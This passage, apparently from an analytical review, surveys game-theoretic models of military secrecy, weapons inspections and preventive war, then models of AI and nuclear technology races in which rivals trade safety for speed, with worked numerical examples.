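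Five cases are too few to separate the causes of what happened. Israel had a powerful patron, Iraq had a powerful enemy, South Africa was changing its government, the Soviet Union was too dangerous to invade, and Iran was already at war. Any of these differences could have mattered more than what the state said about its weapons. Because there are more plausible explanations than cases, anyone looking for a pattern will be able to find one.

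Even a few cases can disprove a general rule. South Africa shows that a state can destroy its weapons in secret and still satisfy inspectors later. Iran was attacked while its stockpile was in doubt, so doubt does not always deter. The Soviet case shows that a rival with spy planes and a large intelligence service can still overestimate a state's forces by a factor of ten or more for years.

The cases can also show how something happened, if the documents are good enough. South Africa's success depended on material and production records that inspectors could compare, and American estimates of Soviet missiles fell when better photographs arrived. But the cases do not show how likely another state is to become safer by keeping its rivals in doubt.

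## Models of states that arm in secret or refuse inspection

Game theorists use models to study how events might differ if a rival's doubt were removed, since history cannot be rerun to find out. They write down what two governments want and what each knows, work out what each would do if it expected the other to act sensibly, and then change what one of them knows. The results hold only for governments that resemble the ones in the model, so the disagreements in this literature are mostly about assumptions.

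### Why silence should expose the weak

If states could prove their strength without any drawback, by admitting inspectors who never made mistakes, weak states would find it hard to hide their weakness. This follows from an argument that economists call unraveling. Sanford Grossman made it in 1981 about sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do, and it also applies to armies.

If ten states have strengths from 1 to 10 and all stay silent about them, a rival that cannot tell the states apart treats each as average, with a strength of 5.5. The states from 6 to 10 would do better by proving their strength, so they do. The rival now knows that any silent state has a strength between 1 and 5, which averages 3, so states 4 and 5 prove their strength too. This continues until only the weakest state is silent, and the rival can infer its strength. By this argument, an unarmed state gains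 nothing by refusing inspectors.

Unraveling depends on strong states wanting their rivals to know that they are strong, but sometimes they prefer to hide it. Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, points out that a strong state can gain tactical surprise if its opponent goes to war believing it is weak. Lindsey (2018), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, argues more broadly that both weak and strong states can benefit from secrecy, because an opponent that does not know what it faces may choose the wrong military strategy. A state must therefore weigh what it would gain in negotiations by proving its strength against what it would gain on the battlefield by hiding it. This tradeoff explains secrecy about the ability to track submarines better than it explains secrecy about a nuclear bomb.

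Joel Sobel's 1992 article *How (and When) to Communicate with Enemies* models who benefits from doubt about military strength. In the model, as Baliga and Sjöström summarize it, each country's strength is fixed. Weak countries gain from doubt because attackers cannot pick them out, while strong countries dislike it because it stops them from taking advantage of the weak. If these were the only incentives, a strong country would always want inspections.

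### A game between a big power and a small one

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a weak country can choose whether to arm. A big power that insists on inspections may therefore face more weapons than if it had stayed in doubt.

Their game has two players, a big power that everyone knows is armed and a small power that starts without advanced weapons. It runs in this order:

1. The big power privately learns *a*, its gain from attacking an unarmed small power, which can be negative. The small power privately learns whether it is "normal" or "crazy".
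2. The big power can send a message that costs nothing and commits it to nothing.
3. The small power decides whether to pay for a weapons program.
4. If it pays, it privately learns whether the program worked.
5. The small power admits inspectors or refuses them. Inspectors never err, cost the small power very little, and publish what they find.
6. The big power decides whether to attack.

In this model, a "crazy" small power is a rational one that benefits more from owning weapons in peacetime, perhaps because it might share them with terrorists, so it is more dangerous to leave alone. Inspectors can establish whether the small power has weapons, but not whether it is crazy.

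The payoffs depend on whether the small power is armed and whether the big power attacks. Attacking an armed small power lowers the big power's payoff by an extra *c*, and leaving one alone lowers it by *d*, which is larger if the small power is crazy. An attack lowers the small power's payoff by *L*, but being armed reduces this loss by *g*.

| | Small power is armed | Small power is unarmed |
|---|---|---|
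| Big power attacks | Big power gets *a* − *c*; small power gets *g* − *L* | Big power gets *a*; small power gets −*L* |
| Big power does not attack | Big power gets −*d*; a normal small power gets 0 and a crazy one gets more | Both get 0 |

The small power also pays for its program and for any inspection. An attack is assumed to end the threat completely.

Big powers come in three kinds, depending on *a*. Doves have a negative *a* and would not attack even an unarmed small power. Hawks would attack whether or not it was armed. Opportunists would attack an unarmed small power but leave an armed one alone if they thought that power was probably normal. Only opportunists would act differently depending on what inspectors find.

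The model also assumes that the big power would be more willing to attack an armed small power than an unarmed one if it were certain that the armed one was crazy. This assumption stops the unraveling, because showing a weapon can be dangerous if the big power takes it as a sign of craziness.

Baliga and Sjöström look for equilibria, meaning combinations of strategies and beliefs in which neither side would gain by acting differently. In the full disclosure equilibrium, the small power always tries to arm and admits inspectors if it succeeds. The big power can then infer from a refusal that the program failed, as the unraveling argument predicts. In the full ambiguity equilibrium, the small power never admits inspectors, armed or not, so the big power learns nothing from a refusal. The same two governments, with the same aims, could end up in either equilibrium, depending on what each expects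 of the other, and the model does not determine which.

### The example in numbers

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the comparison. Suppose *a* is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so the chance that it exceeds some value *t* is (1 − *t*)/2. Let *c* be 2, and let *d* be 3 for a crazy small power and 1 for a normal one. One small power in ten is crazy. An attack causes the small power a loss of 1.2, and weapons recover 1 of it. A weapons program costs 0.19 and succeeds half the time. Baliga and Sjöström divide the program's cost by the chance of success times the wartime value of the weapons, here 0.5 × 1, which gives a normalized cost of 0.38.

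With these numbers, a big power that leaves an armed small power alone loses 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 on average, and one that attacks it gets *a* − 2. Attacking is better if *a* is above 0.8, so 10% of big powers are hawks. Half are doves, and the remaining 40% are opportunists.

Under full disclosure, both opportunists and hawks may attack an unarmed small power. Its chance of being attacked is 0.5 and it loses 1.2 if attacked, so its expected loss is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. Only hawks attack an armed one, and its expected loss is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. A successful program is therefore worth 0.58, and because programs succeed half the time, trying to arm is worth 0.29. This is more than a program costs, so every small power tries to arm and half succeed. The overall chance of attack is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30.

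Under full ambiguity, the big power cannot tell armed small powers from unarmed ones, so both face the same chance of attack. Weapons help a small power only if it is attacked, in which case they reduce its loss by 1. The expected benefit of a weapons program is therefore half the chance of attack. The program itself lowers the small power's payoff by 0.19, so a normal small power is indifferent about arming when the chance of attack is 0.38.

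The chance of attack has to settle at 0.38. If it were higher, all normal small powers would try to arm, and with so many armed, fewer big powers would attack. If it were lower, no normal small power would arm, and more big powers would attack. Big powers therefore attack when *a* is above 0.24, because (1 − 0.24)/2 = 0.38.

A big power with *a* = 0.24 must be indifferent between attacking and waiting, which determines how many small powers arm. Let *x* be the chance that a normal small power tries to arm. Crazy ones always try, so the chance that the small power is armed is 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.9*x*). Attacking gives the big power 0.24 minus twice that chance, or 0.14 − 0.9*x*. Waiting gives it −0.5 × (0.1 × 3 + 0.9*x* × 1), or −0.15 − 0.45*x*. The two are equal when *x* = 0.29/0.45, about 0.644. The chance that the small power is armed is then 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.58) = 0.34.

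The table compares the two equilibria, ignoring the small cost of inspections.

| | Full disclosure | Full ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a normal small power tries to arm | 1 | 0.644 |
| Chance that the small power is armed | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Chance of attack if it is armed | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Chance of attack if it is unarmed | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Overall chance of attack | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Payoff to a dove | −0.60 | −0.44 |
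| Payoff to an opportunist with *a* = 0.24 | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Payoff to the mildest hawk, with *a* = 0.8 | −0.20 | 0.12 |
| Payoff to a normal small power | −0.50 | −0.456 |

Every kind of big power does better under ambiguity. The opportunist with *a* = 0.24 gains the least, 0.04, because it has the most use for information. A normal small power also does better, mainly because it no longer has to pay for a program every time. A crazy small power prefers disclosure if owning weapons in peacetime is worth more than about 0.31 to it, because disclosure would stop opportunists from attacking it when it is armed.

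Yet attacks are more frequent under ambiguity, and almost all of the increase is in attacks on armed small powers. The chance of such an attack rises from 0.05 to about 0.13, while the chance of an attack on an unarmed small power stays at about 0.25. The extra attacks are mistakes by opportunists, who would not have attacked if they had known about the weapons. The two governments can still prefer ambiguity because the payoffs count only their own gains and losses, including whatever a hawk gains from a war. In this example, someone concerned mainly with avoiding war would choose disclosure, and someone concerned mainly with the spread of weapons would choose ambiguity.

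Baliga and Sjöström explain the benefit to the big power as a kind of commitment. An opportunistic big power cannot credibly promise to spare a small power that it finds to be unarmed. If it forgoes inspections, it cannot tell which small powers are unarmed, so they have less reason to arm.

The agreement between big and small powers is fragile because it depends on the cost of the program. Let *t* be the value of *a* above which big powers attack under ambiguity, which changes with that cost. A big power exactly at *t* gets −0.2 − *t* under ambiguity and 0.5*t* − 0.6 under disclosure, so it prefers ambiguity only if *t* is below about 0.267, which requires a normalized cost above about 0.367. Below that cost, ambiguity prevents too little arming to make up for the mistakes it causes, and some opportunists want inspections. If the normalized cost is above 0.40, a normal small power that could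 not hide its weapons would not arm, provided the big power took any armed state to be crazy. Baliga and Sjöström accept that the conventional case for inspections is then correct. The example's 0.38 falls in the narrow gap between these limits. Other numbers would make the gap wider or narrower, and nothing in the model suggests that real weapons programs would fall inside it.

### When the big power asks for inspections

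The opening message makes no difference in either of these equilibria, but it does in a third, which Baliga and Sjöström call the mixed inspections equilibrium. Here the big power sends either a conciliatory message or a tough one that amounts to a demand for inspections. After a tough message, the small power tries to arm and admits inspectors if it succeeds. After a conciliatory message, it refuses inspectors, and a normal small power is less likely to arm.

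Opportunists in the middle of the range send the tough message because they are the least sure whether to attack. Doves and hawks both send the conciliatory message, because neither would use the information and both would rather the small power stayed unarmed. A small power that receives a conciliatory message therefore cannot tell whether it comes from a dove or from a hawk that has already decided to attack.

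This equilibrium exists at a normalized cost of 0.35 but not at 0.38, because at 0.38 no big power would want to send the tough message. At 0.35, big powers with *a* between about 0.23 and 0.34, roughly 5% of them, demand inspections and accept that the small power will certainly try to arm. The rest are conciliatory, and a normal small power then tries to arm with a probability of about 0.74.

Friendly words must also come mostly from doves, or the small power would arm anyway. Hawks, as a share of hawks and doves together, must be below the normalized cost. This holds easily in the example, where the share is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. Baliga and Sjöström expect hawks to be rare when the weapons are nuclear, since few leaders would attack a state they knew had a nuclear bomb unless they had strong evidence that it was about to share its weapons with terrorists.

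### Bargaining over arms that nobody can see

Ambiguity can lead to fewer weapons in Baliga and Sjöström's game. In other models, it mostly makes war more likely, but states create it anyway.

In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) model two states that start with no secrets, whereas most theories of war start with governments that already have them. Each state invests in its military, then they bargain over a dispute, and if bargaining fails they fight. Across a large class of such models, Meirowitz and Sartori find that each state has reason to keep the other uncertain about exactly how much it has built, even though this uncertainty creates a risk of war.

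Suppose a rival expects a state to build ten divisions and offers terms that a state with ten would accept. The state could secretly build only five, get the same terms and save money. If the rival came to expect five, it would offer less, and the state might do better by secretly building ten and refusing the offer. No predictable number of divisions is stable, so each side has to guess. Sometimes the rival guesses too low and offers so little that a well-armed state would rather fight than accept.

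On this account, states create much of the uncertainty that leads them into wars. Meirowitz and Sartori think this explains why governments spend so much on military secrecy and why they so often disagree about who is stronger. It also means that better intelligence might not end the uncertainty, because states would have a reason to look for new ways to hide what they have.

### Attacking on suspicion

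Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, study preventive war against a state that might be arming. They find that if the rival can see every military investment, there is no war, however large the shift in power would be. The rival would attack any state that started to build, so no state starts. War becomes possible when a state might build in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. Its rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

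Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has a hidden weapons program, which would succeed unless stopped. The government would lose 100 if the program succeeded, and 15 if it fought a war to prevent this. Waiting has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the government does better by attacking, even though the rival probably has no program. It should attack whenever it thinks the chance is above 15%. If it always attacked at 20%, four out of five of its wars would be against states with no program. Debs and Monteiro call such wars "mistaken", and object to calling them accidental, because the government chose them sensibly given what it knew.

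The same arithmetic supports two of their claims about 2003. They argue that the attacks of September 11 made American leaders expect much worse consequences from an Iraqi bomb. If the expected loss in the example doubled to 200, a suspicion of 7.5% would be enough to justify war. They also explain why the United States did not attack North Korea, which did have a nuclear program. North Korea's conventional forces could have done great damage to the United States and its allies, and a North Korean bomb would have changed less because the United States already had few military options there. If war would do more damage than it would prevent, it is not justified even when the program is certain to exist.

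The 20% in the example was an assumption, but in a full model the rival's own choices determine it. The political scientist William Spaniel restates the argument as a game in which the rival decides whether to build while the government decides whether to attack, and neither sees the other's choice. Neither can be predictable, because the rival would always build if the government never attacked, and would never build if the government always attacked.

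Suppose building costs the rival 16 and a successful program brings it 20. It is indifferent about building when it has an 80% chance of getting away with it, so the government attacks 20% of the time. The government is indifferent when the rival builds 15% of the time. All four combinations then occur:

| | Rival is building | Rival is not building |
|---|---|---|
| Government attacks | 3% | 17% |
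| Government does not attack | 12% | 68% |

The government loses 15 on average, the same as if it always went to war. If it could see what the rival was doing, it would lose nothing.

Spaniel's main criticism is that the two could make a deal. The rival gains only 20 − 16 = 4 from building undisturbed, so a payment of slightly more than 4 would persuade it not to build, even if nobody could check, and the government would pay much less than the 15 it would lose otherwise. Deals fail when weapons are cheap to build. If the program cost only 2, the government would have to pay more than 18 and would rather fight. Spaniel therefore thinks inspectors can help even if they cannot find everything. Closing the easiest places to build makes a program more expensive, so the rival would accept a smaller payment. If inspections raised the cost from 2 to 8, a payment just over 12 would be enough, and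 the rival could end up better off than before.

Debs and Monteiro reply that inspections matter mainly because of the information they provide, and that Spaniel's single-round model leaves out much of what happens when two states face each other for years. A government that expects to miss future attempts to arm may fight even if it is satisfied that its rival has no program now. They also dispute Spaniel's claim that imperfect information did not cause the Iraq war, since by his own reasoning a war of this kind could not happen without it. Both points about inspections can be true, because a state that has to hide its program will usually pay more for it and also run a greater risk of discovery.

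### Doubt compared with inspections

In *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament* (2010), Brett Benson and Quan Wen, then both at Vanderbilt University, model a big power that can attack a small power, do nothing, or offer to pay it to give up its nuclear weapons and let outsiders check. A "motivated" small power values nuclear weapons for their own sake, while a "normal" one has a use for them only if it is attacked. The big power worries only about weapons held by the motivated kind, but it cannot see which kind it faces or whether the small power has armed.

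They find what they call a nuclear security dilemma, in which even a normal small power arms if it expects an attack, and the big power attacks because it expects weapons. With some payoffs, war and peace are both equilibria, so two governments could fight only because each expected the other to. They also find that the big power never pays the small power with certainty. If payment were certain, the small power would have no reason to spend money on weapons first, and the big power would have no reason to pay an unarmed state.

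Benson and Wen (2012), in *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, compare this game with one in which the big power always sees whether the small power has armed, but still doesn't know why. They ask why nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty if states can deter rivals so easily by keeping them in doubt, and conclude that doubt rarely works better than inspections.

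Suppose one small power in five is motivated and values a bomb at 70, which makes it hard to buy off. Building a bomb costs 20. The big power loses 50 if it attacks an armed small power, 10 if it attacks an unarmed one, and 60 if it leaves a motivated one with a bomb. If it cannot see who has armed, it knows only that the motivated small powers have. It would lose 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 18 on average by attacking and 0.2 × 60 = 12 by waiting, so it waits, and normal small powers stay unarmed and safe.

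If inspections let the big power see the weapons, and only motivated small powers arm, a bomb reveals its owner's motives. The big power then prefers attacking, which loses it 50, to living with the bomb, which loses it 60. If war would leave the small power worse off than staying peaceful and unarmed, the threat of attack deters it from arming. Nobody arms and there is no war, so inspections produce a better result than doubt did.

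But the threat of attack would not stop a small power whose weapons were so useful in war that it would come out ahead even after paying for them and being attacked. Even normal small powers would then sometimes arm, and the big power would sometimes attack. Benson and Wen find deterrence by doubt only in this case, and everyone does at least as well as under inspections only if a motivated small power also values owning the weapon more than using it in a war. They suggest India before its 1998 tests as a possible case. Few small states could expect to profit from a war with a much stronger one, so the first condition looks even more restrictive than they imply.

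Benson and Wen divide the possible combinations of worry and motivation into six regions. War is less likely under doubt than under inspections in only one region. In the other five, inspections either make war less likely or make no difference. The spread of weapons follows a similar pattern. This is weaker evidence for inspections than it looks, because the regions are areas on a diagram, and most real disputes could fall in one small region.

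They also reject the idea that a state can extract more money by keeping others in doubt about its program. In their model, inspections make payments more likely because the big power can see that there is a weapon to buy and that the small power has given it up. They compare this with the help countries get with peaceful nuclear technology when they accept safeguards. In 2010 the International Atomic Energy Agency spent $114 million on 890 projects to provide such help.

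Benson and Wen's model differs from Baliga and Sjöström's mainly in what the big power wants. Benson and Wen's big power gains nothing by attacking an unarmed country, so a small power that can prove it is unarmed is safe, whereas Baliga and Sjöström's opportunists attack exactly the countries that prove this. A weak state deciding whether to admit inspectors therefore needs to know whether its rival fears it or wants something from it. Historians debate much the same question about why the United States invaded Iraq.

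### How much depends on the assumptions

In Baliga and Sjöström's ambiguity equilibrium, no small power ever reveals a weapon, so the big power has no experience of what such a revelation would mean. Baliga and Sjöström assume it would conclude that the small power was crazy, and the equilibrium relies on this belief. In their numerical example, every big power would then attack, so an armed small power has good reason not to reveal its weapon.

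If the big power instead kept its original estimate of a 10% chance that the small power was crazy, only hawks would attack a small power that revealed a weapon, and its chance of being attacked would fall from 38% to 10%. Armed small powers would then reveal their weapons, and the big power would again infer that silent ones were unarmed. With these numbers, the chance of attack after a revelation equals the big power's estimate of the chance that the small power is crazy. Ambiguity therefore lasts only if seeing a weapon raises that estimate from 10% to about 38% or more.

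Baliga and Sjöström defend the assumption by asking which kind of small power would gain most from revealing a weapon. Revealing one helps only if it prevents an attack, and a crazy small power gains more than a normal one from keeping its weapons in peace. It would therefore risk revealing a weapon for a smaller improvement in its chances of avoiding attack, so the big power should suspect it first. Game theorists commonly reason about surprises this way, but real governments may not. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons openly in 1998, and no big power attacked either of them, though others already knew a great deal about both countries.

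Baliga and Sjöström describe another reason an armed state might stay silent about its weapons. A "tough dove" is a big power that would never attack an unarmed country but would attack an armed one to remove the danger, even if learning of the weapons did not change its view of how crazy the country was. A small power that feared tough doves would hide its weapons, and its silence would also protect unarmed countries from opportunists.

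The assumption that inspectors are perfect is easier to relax. Suppose inspectors find existing weapons 80% of the time, and the chance that the small power is armed is 0.34 before they arrive. If they find nothing, that chance falls to 0.34 × 0.2 / (0.34 × 0.2 + 0.66), or about 9%. If nothing else in the example changed, the chance of attack would be about 0.47, compared with 0.50 after a perfect inspection and 0.38 with no inspection. An honest small power would keep only a little of its protection. However, a 9% chance could be far too high for a big power bent on prevention. In the Debs and Monteiro example, that chance would justify war once the expected loss was more than about 167.

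Real inspections can also harm the country that admits them much more than they do in these models, because the access that lets a rival verify compliance can also expose military weaknesses. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have modeled this transparency-security trade-off for arms control. A refusal would then be weaker evidence of either weapons or a bluff.

All of these models have a single rival. Baliga and Sjöström leave a game with several big powers to future work, but they expect those powers to want different things, since a dove would discourage inspections that an opportunist might demand. If a country publicly proves it is unarmed to reassure a frightened rival, any opportunist nearby learns it too. Theorists have used this dilemma to explain Saddam's behavior, and Debs and Monteiro concede that he may have had several audiences in mind. They doubt that this explains the war, because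 he had faced the same audiences for more than a decade before the United States invaded.

A small power's "chance" of arming need not mean that its government decides at random, which some readers find implausible. Baliga and Sjöström suppose that each small power knows its own costs of arming and arms only if they are low enough. A big power that cannot see those costs is still unsure whether the small power has armed.

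A more serious simplification is that these models treat a weapons program as either existing or not. Real programs take years and go through several steps, and a rival may be unsure how many are complete. Baliga and Sjöström point out that a state partway through may be open to attack, while one that has finished may be fairly safe. Doubt about a program's progress could therefore protect a state at one stage and endanger it at another.

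## Models and experiments on technology races

In a technology race, each side knows that the other is building the same thing, so the doubt is about who is ahead, not whether a weapon exists. The main danger may instead be that a state rushing to finish first neglects safety and causes an accident that harms everyone, including itself.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem as a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its performance is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the best performance wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

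A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if any team causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − η, where η is its enmity toward the rival. At an enmity of 0, the team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, μ, determines how much a team can achieve by being reckless. A team that gives up all safety adds one point to its performance. That can overturn any ranking if capabilities run from 0 to 1, but few rankings if they run from 0 to 10.

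Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own, and in the third, every team knows every team's. They thought AI research in 2013 was close to the first condition, because organizations knew what money and staff they had but not how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it.

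Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, apply the model to two states and add luck, so the better performer does not always win. They define a race's decisiveness as how strongly performance affects who wins. Armstrong and colleagues' race is the most decisive case, since the slightest lead in performance guarantees victory.

### A race without luck

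Suppose two states with an enmity of 1 are in a fully decisive race, and each is equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 2.

If neither state knows even its own capability, both choose the same safety *s* and each wins half the time. A state that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/2. Since a win is worth *s*, the state gains *s*ε/2. But it also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the half of races it would have won anyway, so it loses ε/2. Whenever *s* is below 1, the loss is larger than the gain, so both states choose full safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

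If each state knows its own capability, its best choice is to set its safety at half its capability. To see why, suppose the rival does this. The rival's performance is then half its capability, so it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A state with capability *x* and safety *s* wins with probability *x* − *s*, so its expected payoff is *s*(*x* − *s*), which is greatest when *s* is *x*/2. When both states do this, the more capable one always wins. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 1/3.

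If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, the laggard gets nothing if the leader wins, so it will accept any risk short of certain disaster to overtake. If the leader's safety were greater than its lead, the laggard could overtake it this way, so the leader has to reduce its safety until the laggard could win only by giving up all of its own. In a quarter of races the lead is 1 or more, and the leader can be completely safe. Over all races the leader's safety averages 7/12, so the risk of disaster is 5/12.

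The same formulas give the risk for other ranges of capability:

| Capabilities range from 0 to | No one knows any capability | Each state knows its own | Everything is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| 10 | 0 | about 1.3% | about 9.7% |

In every row, the race is safest when governments know nothing about any laboratory, including their own. But they cannot easily forget what they know about their own laboratories, so the practical comparison is between the last two columns. With an enmity of 1, publicity makes no difference when μ is 1 or less, and makes the race more dangerous when μ is higher.

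### Close rivals and distant ones

Publicity does not make every race more dangerous. Here are four possible pairs of states in the same example, with capabilities between 0 and 2:

| Leader's capability | Laggard's capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.4 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 60% | 30% |
| 1.8 | 1.6 | 10% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 60% | 90% |

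Making capabilities public reduces the risk when the leader is more than twice as capable as the laggard, because the leader learns that it can be careful without losing the race. If the gap is smaller, the leader learns that being careful could lose it the race, so publicity increases the risk. This effect is worst when two states are strong and closely matched, because each would otherwise assume that it was probably well ahead.

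With capabilities drawn this way, the leader is more than twice as capable in exactly half of all races. If safety had no upper limit, the gains and losses from publicity would cancel out. But a state with a lead of 1 is already completely safe, so the last 0.4 of a 1.4 lead adds no safety. This limit accounts for the whole difference between 1/3 and 5/12. It also explains why publicity looks worse as μ rises, since more leaders then have a larger lead than they can use.

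Publicity can be safer when enmity is lower. In a fully decisive race between two states with enmity η, the risk is (1 + η)²/(3μ²) with private knowledge, when μ is at least 1 + η, and η/μ − η²/(3μ²) with public knowledge, when μ is at least η. Where both formulas apply, publicity is riskier if μ is greater than ((1 + η)² + η²)/(3η) and safer if μ is below that threshold, which is about 1.67 at an enmity of 0.5. Emery-Xu and colleagues print the condition with a cube where their own limiting strategies give a square. This is probably a misprint, but using the cube would raise the threshold to about 2.42.

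In these examples, enmity affects the risk more than whether knowledge of capabilities is public or private. When capabilities range up to 2, making that knowledge private instead of public lowers the risk from 42% to 33%. Halving the enmity while keeping the knowledge public lowers it to 23%. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, show one way enmity could fall. If competitors agree in advance that the winner will give part of its gains to causes they all value, losing is less bad for them, and they have less reason to take risks.

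Additional competitors usually make the race more dangerous. When each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five doubles the risk of disaster from 1/3 to 2/3 if capabilities range up to 2, but lowers it from about 1.3% to 0.5% if they range up to 10. The risk falls in the second case because only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to be the best of five than the better of two.

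### When luck matters

Emery-Xu and colleagues represent decisiveness with a number *m*. A state that leads by *k* in performance wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*mk*)). If *m* is 0, performance makes no difference and each state wins half the time. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time when *m* is 1, 65% when it is 6, and more than 99% when it is 50.

Lower decisiveness usually makes a race safer, since a state gains less by cutting corners if luck may decide the result anyway. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove this for the two conditions in which states do not know their rival's capability. When capabilities are public knowledge, the pattern is slightly less regular, but the risk is much higher in very decisive races than in races that depend mostly on luck.

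Luck increases safety most in races between close rivals, where public knowledge of capabilities does the most harm. If two states with an enmity of 1 know that they are equally capable, each chooses a safety level of 2/*m*, or full safety if *m* is 2 or less. They take no precautions in a fully decisive race, but as luck plays a larger part, their safety level rises to 0.1 when *m* is 20 and to about 0.33 when *m* is 6.

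As capability becomes less decisive and luck matters more, states that do not know their rival's capability adjust more slowly. The weak ones were already taking large risks in the hope that their rival was weaker still, and a little luck hardly changes their behavior. But luck lets weak, reckless states beat strong, careful ones more often. So as decisiveness falls from a high level, the risk drops quickly when capabilities are public and slowly when they are private, and at some point it becomes safer for them to be public.

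In the paper's main example, where the enmity is 0.9 and capabilities go up to 1.44, this happens at an *m* of about 6, above which publicity is riskier. The example gives only a weak reason to avoid publicity, because private and public knowledge carry almost the same risk in a fully decisive race, about 49.5%. The gap is wider if capability matters more. With the same enmity and capabilities up to 2, the risk in a fully decisive race is 30% with private knowledge and 38% with public knowledge.

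Nobody has measured the decisiveness of a real race, and Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that doing so would be difficult. They suggest looking at how confident the competitors are about what it takes to succeed. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so extra effort had very uncertain returns. By 1942 the British and American governments were much surer that a bomb was possible and of how to make one. If AI follows this pattern, publicity would be safer early in the race than near the end, when rivals would probably most want to know where they stood.

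These results also depend on the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax it by letting the loser's safety affect the risk too. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so both are less careful. In the fully decisive race with an enmity of 1, capabilities up to 2 and no knowledge, the risk rises from zero to 1/2 if the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's. This version may be closer to AI, where a company in second place can also release a dangerous system.

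### Would a state reveal its position?

The modelers impose each of the three conditions on both states. An outside planner could compare the conditions to find the safest, but the comparison does not show whether a state would choose to reveal its capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave that question, along with spying, to later work. Even if the states could identify the safest condition, they might not end up in it.

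In the fully decisive example, suppose a state knows that it has the highest possible capability, 2, but knows nothing about its rival's. If knowledge stays private, the state is certain to win with full safety, for a payoff of 1. If everything becomes public, its rival may be close behind, and its average payoff falls to 0.75. A state with a capability of 1 or less expects the same payoff either way. So no state gains on average when everything becomes public, and strong states lose.

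A state that had secretly learned its rival's capability would be more selective about disclosure. If its own capability were 1.4 and its rival's 0.2, it would want both to be public, because it could then be completely safe and still win. If its rival's were 1.3, it would much rather keep quiet. But a rival that understood this might take silence as a sign that the race was close, just as silence is taken as a sign of weakness in the usual unraveling argument.

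None of the three conditions covers one-sided disclosure, and neither team of modelers analyzes it. A government that published its own capability while its rival stayed silent would create a race in which one side knows more than the other.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing itself is likely to make states more secretive, and that secrecy makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. If so, governments would tend to disclose less as the race intensified, whether or not this made anyone safer.

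### The fear of a German bomb

During the Second World War, the United States hurried to build an atomic bomb partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. German scientists were well behind. Albert Einstein, who in 1939 had urged President Roosevelt to take up the subject, told Newsweek in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

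Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Manhattan Project as an example of trading safety for speed. The physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but some were still uneasy when they tested the first bomb in July 1945.

Overestimating a rival can lead a state to take unnecessary risks. Suppose a state with a capability of 1.5 faces a rival with 0.3 but believes that the rival has 1.4. In the fully decisive race with an enmity of 1, it could win with complete safety. Because it believes its lead is only 0.1, it chooses a safety of 0.1 and accepts a 90% risk of disaster. None of the three information conditions includes such a mistake, because even states that do not know their rival's capability know the true odds of each possibility. Real intelligence agencies often do not know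 those odds, as the missile gap showed.

Openness about Germany's bomb program would have been reassuring only because the program had failed. If German scientists had been a few months behind, openness would have given both sides more reason to rush. Doubt about Germany also cannot explain all of the Manhattan Project's risk-taking, since Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

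Their case for secrecy is weaker. They argue that South Africa avoided a race by hiding its bombs, but it is not clear who would have raced against it.

### Knowing when a rival has stopped

States in a race may also want to know whether their rival is still racing. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. They note that the model may also apply to countries. Each company's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Until both companies have stopped, development carries a risk of a disaster that ends all profits.

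At first, each company wants to continue regardless of what the other does. Later, the risk becomes high enough that each would prefer to stop, but only if its rival stops too. Suppose another month of work carries a 2% risk of disaster but would raise a company's profits by 3% if its rival stood still. Continuing is then worthwhile, but it stops being so once the gain falls below the risk.

If each company immediately sees what the other does, the race ends by that point at the latest. A company that stops knows that its rival will see this, no longer fear falling behind, and stop as well.

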